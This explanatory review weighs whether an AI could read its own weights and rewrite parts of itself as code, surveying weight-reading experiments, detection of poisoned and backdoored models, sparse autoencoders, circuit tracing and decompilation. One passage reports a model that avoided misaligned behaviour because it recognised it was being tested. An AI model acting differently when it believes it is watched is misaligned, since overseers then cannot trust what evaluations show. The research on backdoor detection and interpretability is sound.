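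These tests also differ from the reading premise because the models had to say what a network was trained to do, whereas RicG's scenario requires knowing how the network does it. Someone who recognises Breakout from the paddle's row still doesn't know how the network predicts where the ball will land, or whether it predicts this at all. A system would need to know this to rewrite the network as code. The models have recovered a complete program from a Breakout network, but Astra had written that network's weights itself from a set of rules, so the network contained a tidy program to recover.

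### Finding a poisoned model

Takehi and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that AI systems might find hidden problems in a model without running it. Goworek and colleagues tested this idea. They gave Astra text files containing two language models of 190 million weights each and told it that one was poisoned. The poisoned model had been trained on examples that taught it to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra could open the files but could not run code. In harder versions, it had to choose between two adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves, for a language model with 800 million weights. Every task was a choice between two options, so guessing would be right half the time.

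| What the model had to find | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| Adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger, Astra at high effort | 13 of 32 | No better than chance |
| The same, Astra at extra-high effort | 17 of 32 | No better than chance |

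The counts for Qwen in the first two rows leave out runs that reached a limit of 300 turns.

Guessing would get ten out of ten about once in a thousand tries, so Astra could almost certainly tell the first pair apart. Guessing would get seven or more out of ten about one time in six, so that score is little evidence of skill. Guessing would get 23 or more out of 32 about one time in a hundred, but those 32 runs used four adapters in different arrangements, so it is hard to know how Astra would do on others.

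Astra did not identify the trigger or describe the malicious behaviour in any of these tasks, even when its verdict was correct. In all ten runs on the first pair, it noticed that the input weights for a handful of special tokens, which hardly ever occur in normal text, had been trained in one model but still looked random in the other. It took those tokens to be the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. For the model poisoned afterwards, Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that someone had trained it to stop writing early.

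Astra cannot have read most of these weights either. If each number takes about five tokens to write, the two models' weights would fill nearly two billion tokens. The Qwen runs that reached the turn limit had read about ten million tokens, probably with some repetition. Even a thorough run would cover less than one per cent of the weights. This matters little when the clue is in an obvious place, such as the input weights of unused tokens, but an algorithm spread over many layers would be much harder to find by sampling.

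These results are preliminary in other ways. Most come from one to five runs per model and task, although the audits had more. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra wrote most of the code for the experiments that tested them, and nobody outside the team has reviewed that code.

### Reading with tools

Takehi and colleagues also let Astra use programs in some experiments. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Honnibal (2026) objected that their summary didn't distinguish these experiments from the ones without programs, so readers would credit Astra's best results to looking at raw numbers. He sorted the experiments by what Astra had available. The following ones involved reading an existing network:

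| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game | 17,253 | Raw weights only | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape that a network draws | 24,000 | Raw weights only | 3 of 3 |
| Repair the controller of a simulated car | 172,000 | Raw weights and a recording of one failure | Success rate from 0 to 100% |
| Name a model's language and find its copying heads | 7.2 million | Python | Correct for 3 of 3 models |
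| Pick the sycophantic model from a pair | 270 million | Python | Failed |
| The same | 270 million | Python and the model's attention patterns on up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 |
| Improve a language model's maths | 800 million | Python and up to 50 forward passes | Score from 7.9% to 48.1% |

A forward pass is one run of the network, here on a batch of practice problems. Astra read raw weights unaided only in the three experiments with the smallest networks. It used Python in every experiment on a language model, and in the two that produced results on the larger language models, it also used information from running the model.

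The copying heads are the clearest case of Astra finding a mechanism in a trained network. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a copying head helps the model repeat something from earlier in the text. A researcher can find copying heads by multiplying the matrices that a head applies to the information it carries. If the combined matrix turns most patterns into something close to themselves, as when (1, 0) becomes (0.9, 0.1), the head is copying what it carries. Astra did this for three small language models that work letter by letter. Maier notes that Astra's list of copying heads exactly matched the list found by measurement each time.

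He adds that Elhage and colleagues had published the method years earlier, and Astra applied it without a reminder. Neel Nanda reacted similarly to the whole post. In a message that Goworek and colleagues cite, he called the paper cool but thought it showed Astra doing "old school mechanistic interpretability research rather than anything spooky".

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user whatever the facts, was harder to find. Astra failed in all four attempts to pick the sycophantic model when it had the weights and Python but could not run the models. It picked correctly in all three pairs when it could see which words the models attended to in texts it chose. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that Astra could do the task. The four failures are somewhat stronger evidence that it could not do so from the weights alone, because the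 model examined was larger and there is no textbook method for finding a trait like sycophancy in a model's weights.

The improvement in maths attracted the most attention. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, often repeats itself until it reaches its length limit, and its makers warn users about this. Astra read some of the model's answers and confirmed the looping. It then wrote pairs of short texts, with and without repetition, and compared the model's activations on them to find a direction that represented looping. It subtracted this direction from 0.016 per cent of the weights, in two layers. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93 to 33 per cent, and the score on a standard set of 500 maths problems rose about sixfold.

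*A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this edit is a form of activation steering, a known technique for pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. A layer's output is a sum of terms *a*ᵢ**w**ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i* and **w**ᵢ is the list of its output weights. The edit subtracts *c*ᵢ**r** from each **w**ᵢ, where **r** is the looping direction and *c*ᵢ is how much of it to remove. This changes the output by −(*c*₁*a*₁ + *c*₂*a*₂ + …)**r**, so the edit always pushes along **r**, by an amount that depends on the current activations.

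The prompt had also mentioned looping as a possible problem, so Astra only had to find where in the network a suspected fault showed up, and in which direction. It did not have to work out how Qwen does mathematics, and the edit added no mathematical ability. The same procedure barely helped Gemma 3, a model that rarely loops, raising its score from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent.

Editing a neural network accurately is a good test of whether an AI system can read it, since changing one behaviour without disturbing others requires some knowledge of which weights do what. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for reading, repairing and writing weights under strict limits on trial and error, found that this ability is at an early stage. The models it tested were not precise enough to patch a fault or compress a large language model without serious damage elsewhere.

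### Which kind of reading the argument needs

Under the access premise, the AI already has tools for analysis, so the argument requires only that it can read a network with them. Astra's trouble reading networks without tools is therefore only a minor problem for the scenario.

The Turing team found no sign that the models have the native understanding of weights that Takehi and colleagues described. They concluded that the models rely on heuristics, and most of what the models did recover was in the input layer, where the labels were. Unaided reading would have mattered more if the models had understood weights in ways that went beyond the published methods, because they might then have explained networks that those methods can't.

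The evidence is better for RicG's position when AI systems read a network with tools. Astra chose a suitable technique, wrote the code and got correct answers that others could check. Honnibal acknowledges that models from a year or two earlier would have failed. Goworek and colleagues point out that such agents needn't be superhuman to be useful, because interpretability produces far more material than people can inspect and much of the inspection is repetitive. A system that studied itself this way could do this work faster than a human team.

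It would still depend on the methods people have developed. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that Astra's abilities probably emerged only because it had trained on earlier human experiments of the same kind. Astra has also examined only networks thousands of times smaller than itself. It did show one small sign of improving on the methods it learned. Wang and colleagues found that its short invented texts gave a substantially better steering direction than Qwen's real answers would have. This improved one step of a known procedure, but RicG's AGI would have to read parts of a network for which no procedure exists yet.

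## How much of a large network can be explained

Even an AI that was better at interpretability than any person could fail to understand a large network if no explanation of the network was short enough to work with. Nobody has produced a complete explanation of a large language model, but researchers have partial ones and several measurements of how much these leave out.

### Undoing superposition

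Superposition is the main reason a network's activations are so hard to interpret on their own. A layer that outputs 4,096 numbers can represent many more than 4,096 features, because it stores each feature as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across all the numbers. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so features stored this way interfere with each other very little as long as only a few are active at once. But nobody knows in advance what the directions are or how many there are.

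A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find them. It has to reproduce the first network's activations after passing them through a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which are zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a version that works like this:

1. Multiply the activations by a matrix to get a score for each candidate feature.
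2. Keep a fixed number of the highest scores and set the rest to zero.
3. Multiply each remaining score by that feature's direction, and add up the results to get a reconstruction.
4. Measure how far the reconstruction is from the real activations, and adjust the scoring matrix and the directions to reduce the difference.

The photograph network stores a dog's strength minus a car's in one number. An autoencoder might separate these two meanings by learning one feature for the dog, with direction +1, and another for the car, with direction −1, and keeping only the higher score. Given −0.6, it scores the dog −0.6 and the car 0.6, keeps the car's score, and multiplies it by −1 to recover −0.6.

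### What a reconstruction loses

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on the activations of one layer of GPT-4. When they replaced those activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10 per cent as much computing power.

The same autoencoder scores 98.2 per cent on an older measure, which compares the error added by using its reconstruction with the error added by setting all the layer's activations to zero. Zeroing the activations damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. If a model's prediction error is normally 2 and rises to 12 with the activations at zero, a score of 98.2 per cent means an error of 2.18. The extra 0.18 matters because error falls so slowly with more training that removing it could take most of the computing power used to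 train the model.

Larger autoencoders make smaller errors, but some error may remain at any size. Gao and colleagues found that a curve fitted their measurements much better when it included this remaining error. They suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, or structure that an autoencoder can't represent. They also found that larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

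The figure for GPT-4 is two years old and covers one layer, but losses can vary between layers of the same model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used published autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. On the paper's test prompts, the autoencoders missed 6 per cent of the variation in activations at the first layer and 53 per cent at layer 22.

Labelling the features loses more information. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well on the automated test OpenAI had used for GPT-2's neurons, although the feature doesn't activate on most uses of the word. A program written from that label would behave differently from the network.

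### Tracing a circuit

A list of features is not yet an algorithm, because it doesn't show how one feature leads to another. Circuit tracing tries to supply the connections. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed it at Anthropic for models that alternate layers of attention heads with MLP layers (short for "multi-layer perceptron"), which contain the neurons and process each token separately. The method explains one prompt at a time:

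1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to produce an MLP layer's output from its input. In Anthropic's version, a feature that reads from one layer can add to the output of that layer and all later ones.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers, and copy over from the original model where each attention head looks on this prompt. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one, add the difference back as an "error node".
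3. Work out how strongly each active feature drives each later one, by multiplying its activation by the weight that links them.
4. Discard whatever has little influence on the answer. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour.
5. Label the remaining features, group similar ones, and test the account by suppressing a group in the original model.

The third step works because, with attention fixed, the influences on a feature add up. Suppose the "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to "say Austin", and "capital" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4 to it. Together they contribute 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3. Without "Texas", only 0.8 is left, which may be too little to activate "say Austin".

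*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found a circuit of this form in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". It also used a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California's, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step is real, and it resembles a step in a program that looks up the state and then looks up its capital.

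### How much circuit tracing covers

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

A stricter test is to run the transcoder without any error nodes, so that mistakes in one layer carry over into the next. Ameisen and colleagues did this with an 18-layer model and its largest transcoder, which had ten million features. The most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 per cent of prompts. They excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident, so the figure for ordinary text would probably be higher. But half the answers changed even though the test kept the original attention layers, which are a large part of the network.

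Attention is also the largest gap in the explanations. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The traced circuit shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show the algorithm one would want to write down, which is that the model attended to "Sally" because it came after "Aunt". In other cases, error nodes hide almost everything. For example, Claude refused a malware request disguised with odd spelling and capitals, but the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the prompt.

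Newer coverage figures look much better. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for circuit tracing, reports a completeness score of 0.95 and a replacement score of 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines completeness as the average share of a node's direct influences that come from readable nodes rather than error nodes, and the replacement score as the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that travels only along paths without error nodes. The replacement score is usually lower because a path can meet an error node at any step. If 95 per cent of the influence is readable at each of four steps, about 81 per cent reaches the answer without passing through an error node. The new transcoder design in *Cross-Layer TopK* raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 over the comparable layer-by-layer design.

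These scores can't be compared with the 50 per cent because they describe one prompt at a time, with attention fixed and the error nodes still in place. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, reports that removing error nodes from circuits built with sparse autoencoders severely disrupts the model. The features that can be read therefore work only alongside the unexplained computation that the error nodes carry.

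A high score also doesn't guarantee that the features reflect the network's own computation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 published transcoders and found that many of their features were nearly copies of single neurons. In late layers, these copies accounted for about half of all feature activity. The other features tended to change from one training run to the next and did not match the layer's own computation. In the largest transcoder, with about a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in a second run.

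Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only each layer's most active neurons, about 50 in a typical setting, and trained a simple correction for the output. The resulting model matched the original's predictions better than the transcoders did, even though it reproduced the activations less accurately. This partly supports the premise that networks can be read. Some of the variation that current tools miss may not affect behaviour, and single neurons may be easier to read than superposition had led people to expect, at least when they are strongly active. At lower activations, they still responded to several unrelated things.

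### One prompt or every prompt

A traced circuit explains a network's behavior on a single prompt, but a program has to work on inputs its author never saw. A compact program could exist only if the circuits for different prompts shared most of their parts.

The computation on any one prompt may be fairly small. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) searched for the part of a model that best approximates the full model's output. A small part, mostly in the early layers, was enough to reconstruct the probabilities of the most likely next tokens.

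A model can use different circuits for the same task, depending on the prompt. In one standard test, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in three models and found that the circuit changed systematically with the structure of the sentence, so similar prompts had similar circuits. Researchers had treated the circuit for this task as a single mechanism since 2022.

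Ameisen and colleagues had the same difficulty with features. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active in all twelve, but found none. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew, so an account that covers more of the model has more special cases.

Researchers described how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds small numbers across all inputs. Some features detect pairs of final digits, such as 6 and 9, and activate a "say a number ending in 5" feature. Others estimate the size of the sum, and together these give the answer. For most of the model, however, the researchers found the general connections between features hard to understand. Addition is unusually easy to study because they could list every pair of small numbers and see exactly when each feature was active. Even so, they mislabelled several features when they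 relied on example texts alone.

### Why finding circuits is hard in theory

A network might have a compact account that no practical search can find. Gemma-2-2B has 234 attention heads and MLP layers, so there are 2²³⁴, or about 3 × 10⁷⁰, ways to choose which of them belong to a circuit, too many for any computer to try. The problem could still be easy if there is a way to find the circuit without trying every choice. A list of 234 names has even more possible orders, but a computer can sort it in an instant because sorting algorithms don't try them all.

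In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham found that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable in the worst case. Given standard assumptions in computer science, no method can solve these versions both correctly and quickly for every possible network. This limit would hold even for an AI more intelligent than any human, because it applies to all methods, including ones nobody has thought of. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) cites the work in explaining why researchers estimate the importance of components one by one instead of searching through whole circuits.

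A worst-case result concerns the hardest network anyone could construct. Trained networks are shaped by many small adjustments on data full of regularities, so their circuits may be much easier to find. In a similar result about training, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that deciding whether a three-neuron network can fit a given set of examples is intractable in the worst case. People still train networks with billions of weights, because they don't need the best possible weights and their data isn't designed to be hard to fit.

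Researchers interpreting a network can likewise settle for a good enough circuit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a circuit statistically, with computation that grows roughly with the square of the number of layers and the square of their width. Doubling both takes about sixteen times as much computation, which is manageable. However, an approximate method doesn't guarantee that its circuit is the smallest one or that it will work on untested inputs. The hardness results therefore rule out a guaranteed method for all networks, but leave open whether researchers can interpret the next large model.

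### Several explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether only one explanation of a network meets the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability. They trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A program can compute XOR by checking whether at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking whether only the first is 1 and then whether only the second is 1.

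One XOR network had two inner layers of three neurons each, few enough for the researchers to examine every part of it. Many different parts could compute XOR perfectly without the rest, and the neurons in each part could be interpreted in several ways. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and tested each by replacing values inside the network with values it had computed for other inputs, to see whether its output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in several places in the network.

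These experiments show that two incompatible explanations can both pass every standard test. The experiments used tiny networks, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers can also find several different circuits for the same behaviour in a language model, depending on how they analyse it.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what a network is really doing, but a smaller one for RicG. A system replacing part of itself needs only one program that works, and any of the XOR algorithms would do. Méloux and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable to require only that an explanation support correct predictions and changes. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a system can check them all, but two accounts of a language model may agree on every prompt anyone has tried and differ on the next one. If a system converted the wrong account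 into a program, the program would have faults that the system hadn't tested for.

### The dispute over full explanation

Neither theory nor experiment has settled whether large networks have explanations that people can understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the name "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the assumption that they do, and describes it as a conjecture that must be true for the field to succeed.

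In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* describes that goal as "far out of reach", though the team could not rule out achieving it with time and investment. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had once hoped for a full account. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described the new approach as working on safety problems in today's models and testing whether a method helps.

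Disappointing results with sparse autoencoders had contributed to this change of mind. The team spent much of 2024 on them and expected classifiers built from their features to work better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly didn't. The team still considers autoencoders useful for finding things nobody was looking for, but prefers simpler methods when the question is already clear. Its main example of a simpler method comes from a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers at Anthropic used activation steering to suppress this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They could do this by finding one direction in the model's activations, without understanding the whole model.

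An OpenAI researcher defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The post argues that methods that work for unknown reasons may fail without warning on future systems, while a real explanation is more likely to carry over. It cites smaller circuits as evidence of progress. The 2022 circuit for the "Mary and John" task used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the MLP layers. The OpenAI team could by then explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

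The simpler circuits in that comparison come from new models that the team trained to have few connections, not from existing models. The post gives this large qualification in a footnote. The researcher guesses that the method could extend to existing models, but for now aims only for an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. The post also acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised.

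A critic in the comments thought that humans could not, even in principle, fully understand a capable AI, because it absorbs more of the world's detail than any person can hold. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because to be certain of an answer, one must know that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it. For example, when researchers disable one component, others sometimes compensate, which makes the disabled component look unimportant.

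The first half of this objection applies less to RicG's AGI than to people, because the AGI has a larger memory, but the second half applies to both. The defenders of full explanation are also counting on AI to some extent. One of them wrote that existing approaches were promising in the sense that they might lead somewhere after ten years of effort, "plus maybe lots of AI labour".

The argument continued into 2026, when *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objected that practical research has to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, so work survives if it scores well, whether or not it explains anything. Even very small networks were not all explained. In January 2026 another post, *AlgZoo*, presented a collection of uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 weights each.

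### If the AI needs only some parts

RicG can reply that the scenario never required a full account of the network, since a partial understanding (a "grey-box") would be enough. Partial understanding has been useful for other purposes, and the introduction to Wiblin's interview with Nanda suggests that identifying 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would help people "muddle through" on safety.

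The reply makes the reading premise much easier to satisfy but reduces the gain. The abilities that researchers have explained best include copying earlier text, adding small numbers and looking up capitals. Ordinary software already does these well, and a language model can use that software without understanding itself. Improving these abilities would add little to an AI's ability to do research. The abilities that would make it better at research probably involve many features and a lot of attention, which current tools explain worst.

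A component converted to code must also work with the neural layers after it, which were trained on the original component's activations. The AI can write code that produces nearly the same activations, which is safe but improves little except perhaps speed. If it instead changes what the component computes, it has to understand the layers that use the result or retrain them.

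## Turning a trained network into a program

The conversion premise requires that the algorithms in a network, or in the part the AI would improve, can be rewritten as explicit code that does the same work. Writing the network out as one large formula is only a trivial conversion, because the formula has no readable steps.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) shows how different a trivial conversion can be from a useful one. RASP is a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. The researchers proved that any transformer built like GPT-2 has an exact equivalent in a version of RASP, as long as a simpler operation can replace the steps that rescale its activations. The equivalent program has a separate variable for every route information can take through the network, and the number of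 routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. For networks that find the most frequent character in a string, the program had 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 for a four-layer one. After the researchers removed everything that made no real difference to the answers, each program had three lines.

A conversion that would help RicG's AGI has to meet three requirements. The program must behave like the network, even on inputs that nobody tried while writing it. Its steps must be readable, so that the AGI can edit them one at a time. It should also take less compute to run than the network. RicG could relax the last requirement somewhat, since a slow program might be easy to speed up, but a program thousands of times slower than the network would need a lot of improvement before it was worth using.

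### Addition modulo 113

RicG's example of a successful conversion was a small transformer that learned modular addition. In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock. So 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it began to get nearly all of the others right too. From its weights and activations, the researchers worked out the method it had learned, which places numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation:

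1. Choose a frequency *k*, and give each number *n* the angle *kn*/113 of a full turn. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle.
2. Add the angles of the two inputs *a* and *b*, using the identities cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*.
3. For every possible answer *c* from 0 to 112, compute the cosine of the angle between *a* + *b* and *c*. This is cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.
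4. Repeat for each frequency the network uses, add up the cosines for each *c*, and choose the *c* with the highest total.

The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With *k* = 14, the number 100 gets 1,400/113 = 12.389 turns, which leaves the hand 0.389 of a turn from the start. The number 50 gets 6.195 turns, or 0.195. Together they make 0.584 of a turn. The number 37 gets 4.584 turns, which leaves the hand in the same place, so the cosine of the angle between the two positions is 1.

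One frequency would not be enough. At *k* = 14, the wrong answer 45 is at 0.575 of a turn, so close to the right place that its cosine is 0.998, and a little noise could make the network choose it. The other four frequencies put 45 elsewhere on the circle. If all five count equally, the right answer, 37, scores 5, while 45 scores about 1.4 and 38, the number next to the right answer, scores about −2.

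There is good evidence that the network works this way. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, its accuracy fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it did slightly better than the intact network. They also replaced its outputs with a weighted sum of the five cosines, which reduced its already tiny error on the test pairs to about a fifth of what it had been. The explicit algorithm is readable to anyone who knows some trigonometry, and it does at least as well as the network on the behaviour test.

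The network's size also allows a rough comparison of how many multiplications it and an equivalent program need. The network passes 128 numbers between its components and has four attention heads, 512 neurons and 113 outputs. To produce one answer, it uses about 132,000 multiplications for attention, about 131,000 for the neurons and about 14,000 to score the 113 candidates. A program that followed the four steps above, with the sines and cosines stored in a table, would need 20 multiplications to combine the angles and ten to score each candidate.

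| Method | Multiplications for one answer |
|---|---|
| The trained network | About 277,000 |
| The network's algorithm, written as a program | About 1,150 |
| Ordinary arithmetic | None |

With ordinary arithmetic, a program can compute a sum modulo 113 in a few machine instructions. It adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the result is 113 or more.

This last saving comes from replacing the network's algorithm with a different one, which RicG and Herd did not discuss. A programmer recognises that the sum of cosines computes addition modulo 113, discards it, and uses a comparison and a subtraction instead. People had that method long before neural networks, and no amount of tuning the cosines would produce it. Interpretation only reveals which task the network performs, and Nanda and colleagues already knew that because they had chosen the task themselves.

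A system that converted part of itself in this way would gain most if someone already had a better algorithm for what that part does. Otherwise, it would gain only the saving from writing out the network's own method, which is still about 240-fold in this example. A large model may save less, because this network is far bigger than its task requires, and nobody has shown that the parts of a large model that do the difficult work contain nearly as much waste.

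Each network also needs its own analysis. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts how researchers found that changing the training settings could lead a network to learn a qualitatively different method for the same sums.

Modular multiplication is a more encouraging case for RicG. Networks learn it as readily as addition, but they seemed to use almost every frequency, which suggested a more complicated algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent complexity to the analysis, which used waves suited to addition. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. An analysis based on exponents instead of the numbers themselves found only a few prominent frequencies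 and showed that the network was adding exponents.

A network that looks unreadable may therefore only need a better description, and RicG can fairly say that past failures do not prove that conversion is impossible. But in this case mathematicians had worked out the right description long ago, whereas an AI studying its own planning or judgement would have no such theory to use.

### Automatic conversion of small networks

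Nanda and colleagues did their analysis by hand. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process for recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers forward as a memory. Their method, MIPS, has four stages:

1. Train networks of different sizes and look for the smallest one that gets every test example right.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler but equivalent form, and round those that are almost whole numbers.
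3. Look for a pattern in the values that the memory takes. If they are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for instance, each is 1.5 times a whole number plus 0.2, so the network is really storing 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. Search for the shortest formulas that describe how the memory and the output change with each new item, and put them in a Python loop.

MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of 62 small tasks. The test included only tasks that the networks had learned perfectly, so MIPS's 30 failures all came from converting a network into a program. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, tried to work out programs for the same tasks from examples. It solved 30, but missed 13 of those that MIPS solved.

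The program for adding two binary numbers worked through the digits and tracked a carry, as people do on paper. The researchers used verification software to prove that it adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones outside the test set. Being able to prove correctness this way is one of the best reasons to want a program instead of a network.

Another task, adding up the last five numbers in a list, shows why readability needs its own test. Without the second stage, MIPS produced a program that started with values such as 198, −11 and 483 and updated them by rules such as "subtract *b*, add *c*, add 190". With the second stage, the program remembered the last five numbers and added them. Both programs came from networks trained on the same task, but only the second is easy to edit.

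MIPS failed on tasks that sound no harder than the ones it solved. It could convert a network that kept a running total modulo 3, but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8. It also failed on finding the most common number in a list, because the network's memory held continuous quantities that did not fall into separate clusters. The method also scales poorly because, when the memory stores bits, MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to combinations of bits. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

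Michaud and colleagues hope that such methods will one day discover entirely new algorithms, since the methods do not rely on code written by people. So far the evidence is thin, because the researchers wrote the 62 tasks and knew the rule behind each, and the adder that MIPS found is a standard design.

### Decompiling transformers

Huang and colleagues' method is closer to what RicG's scenario needs because it works on transformers, the type of network used in language models, rather than recurrent networks. They trained small transformers on tasks such as sorting, counting and copying, and on artificial languages with simple rules, such as correctly nested brackets. Then they translated each network into a long program that reproduces it exactly, removed the parts that had little effect on the answers, and replaced the remaining tables of numbers with simple named operations where they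 could.

One of the resulting programs copies a string in which no character appears twice. It first records which character comes before each position. It then finds the position that follows the character it has just written, and writes the character there. Given "bdac", it writes "a" after "d". Induction heads in language models do the same thing, and the method recovered this mechanism without anyone pointing it out.

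The method worked only on networks that had learned a general rule. Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to about 50 characters and tested them on strings of up to 150.

| Type of task | Network also handled longer strings | Network failed on longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |
| Artificial languages | 9 of 14 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |

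They argue that the networks in the last column probably have no short program to find, because these networks rely on a tangle of special cases. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the five languages on which a network generalised and the method still failed. The method produced a program for brackets nested up to 2, 4 or 12 deep, but failed for brackets nested up to 3 deep because the simpler rescaling step changed that network's behaviour too much.

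The criterion for success was also less strict than in MIPS. A decompiled program had to give the same answers as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs. This is accurate enough for learning how a network works, but not necessarily for replacing a component that runs thousands of times in a row. If errors were independent, a program that was right 90 per cent of the time would complete ten steps without a mistake only about 35 per cent of the time.

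Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data includes so much grammar and knowledge of the world. They think language models could plausibly contain small programs for particular tasks, as induction heads suggest, but they have not tested this. Their method also assumes an older way of encoding word positions that most current models don't use.

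Another approach is to design the network so that it is easy to convert. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) built a "Discrete Transformer", which stores intermediate results as separate numbers instead of mixing them, so there is little chance of superposition. Each attention head fetches a single number from an earlier position, and each small group of neurons normally combines two numbers. Training starts with soft mixtures of possible inputs and gradually narrows each mixture to a single input. Afterwards, software identifies what each head fetches and searches for a formula that matches each group of neurons.

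The programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers. On the other four, accuracy was 99 per cent for binary addition, 98 per cent for balanced brackets, 67 per cent for binary division by 3, and 2 per cent for the motion of a particle in a magnetic field. Unlike MIPS, the method also handled tasks with continuous quantities, such as a moving average. One of its formulas, *x* + *y* − 2*xy*, equals 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match.

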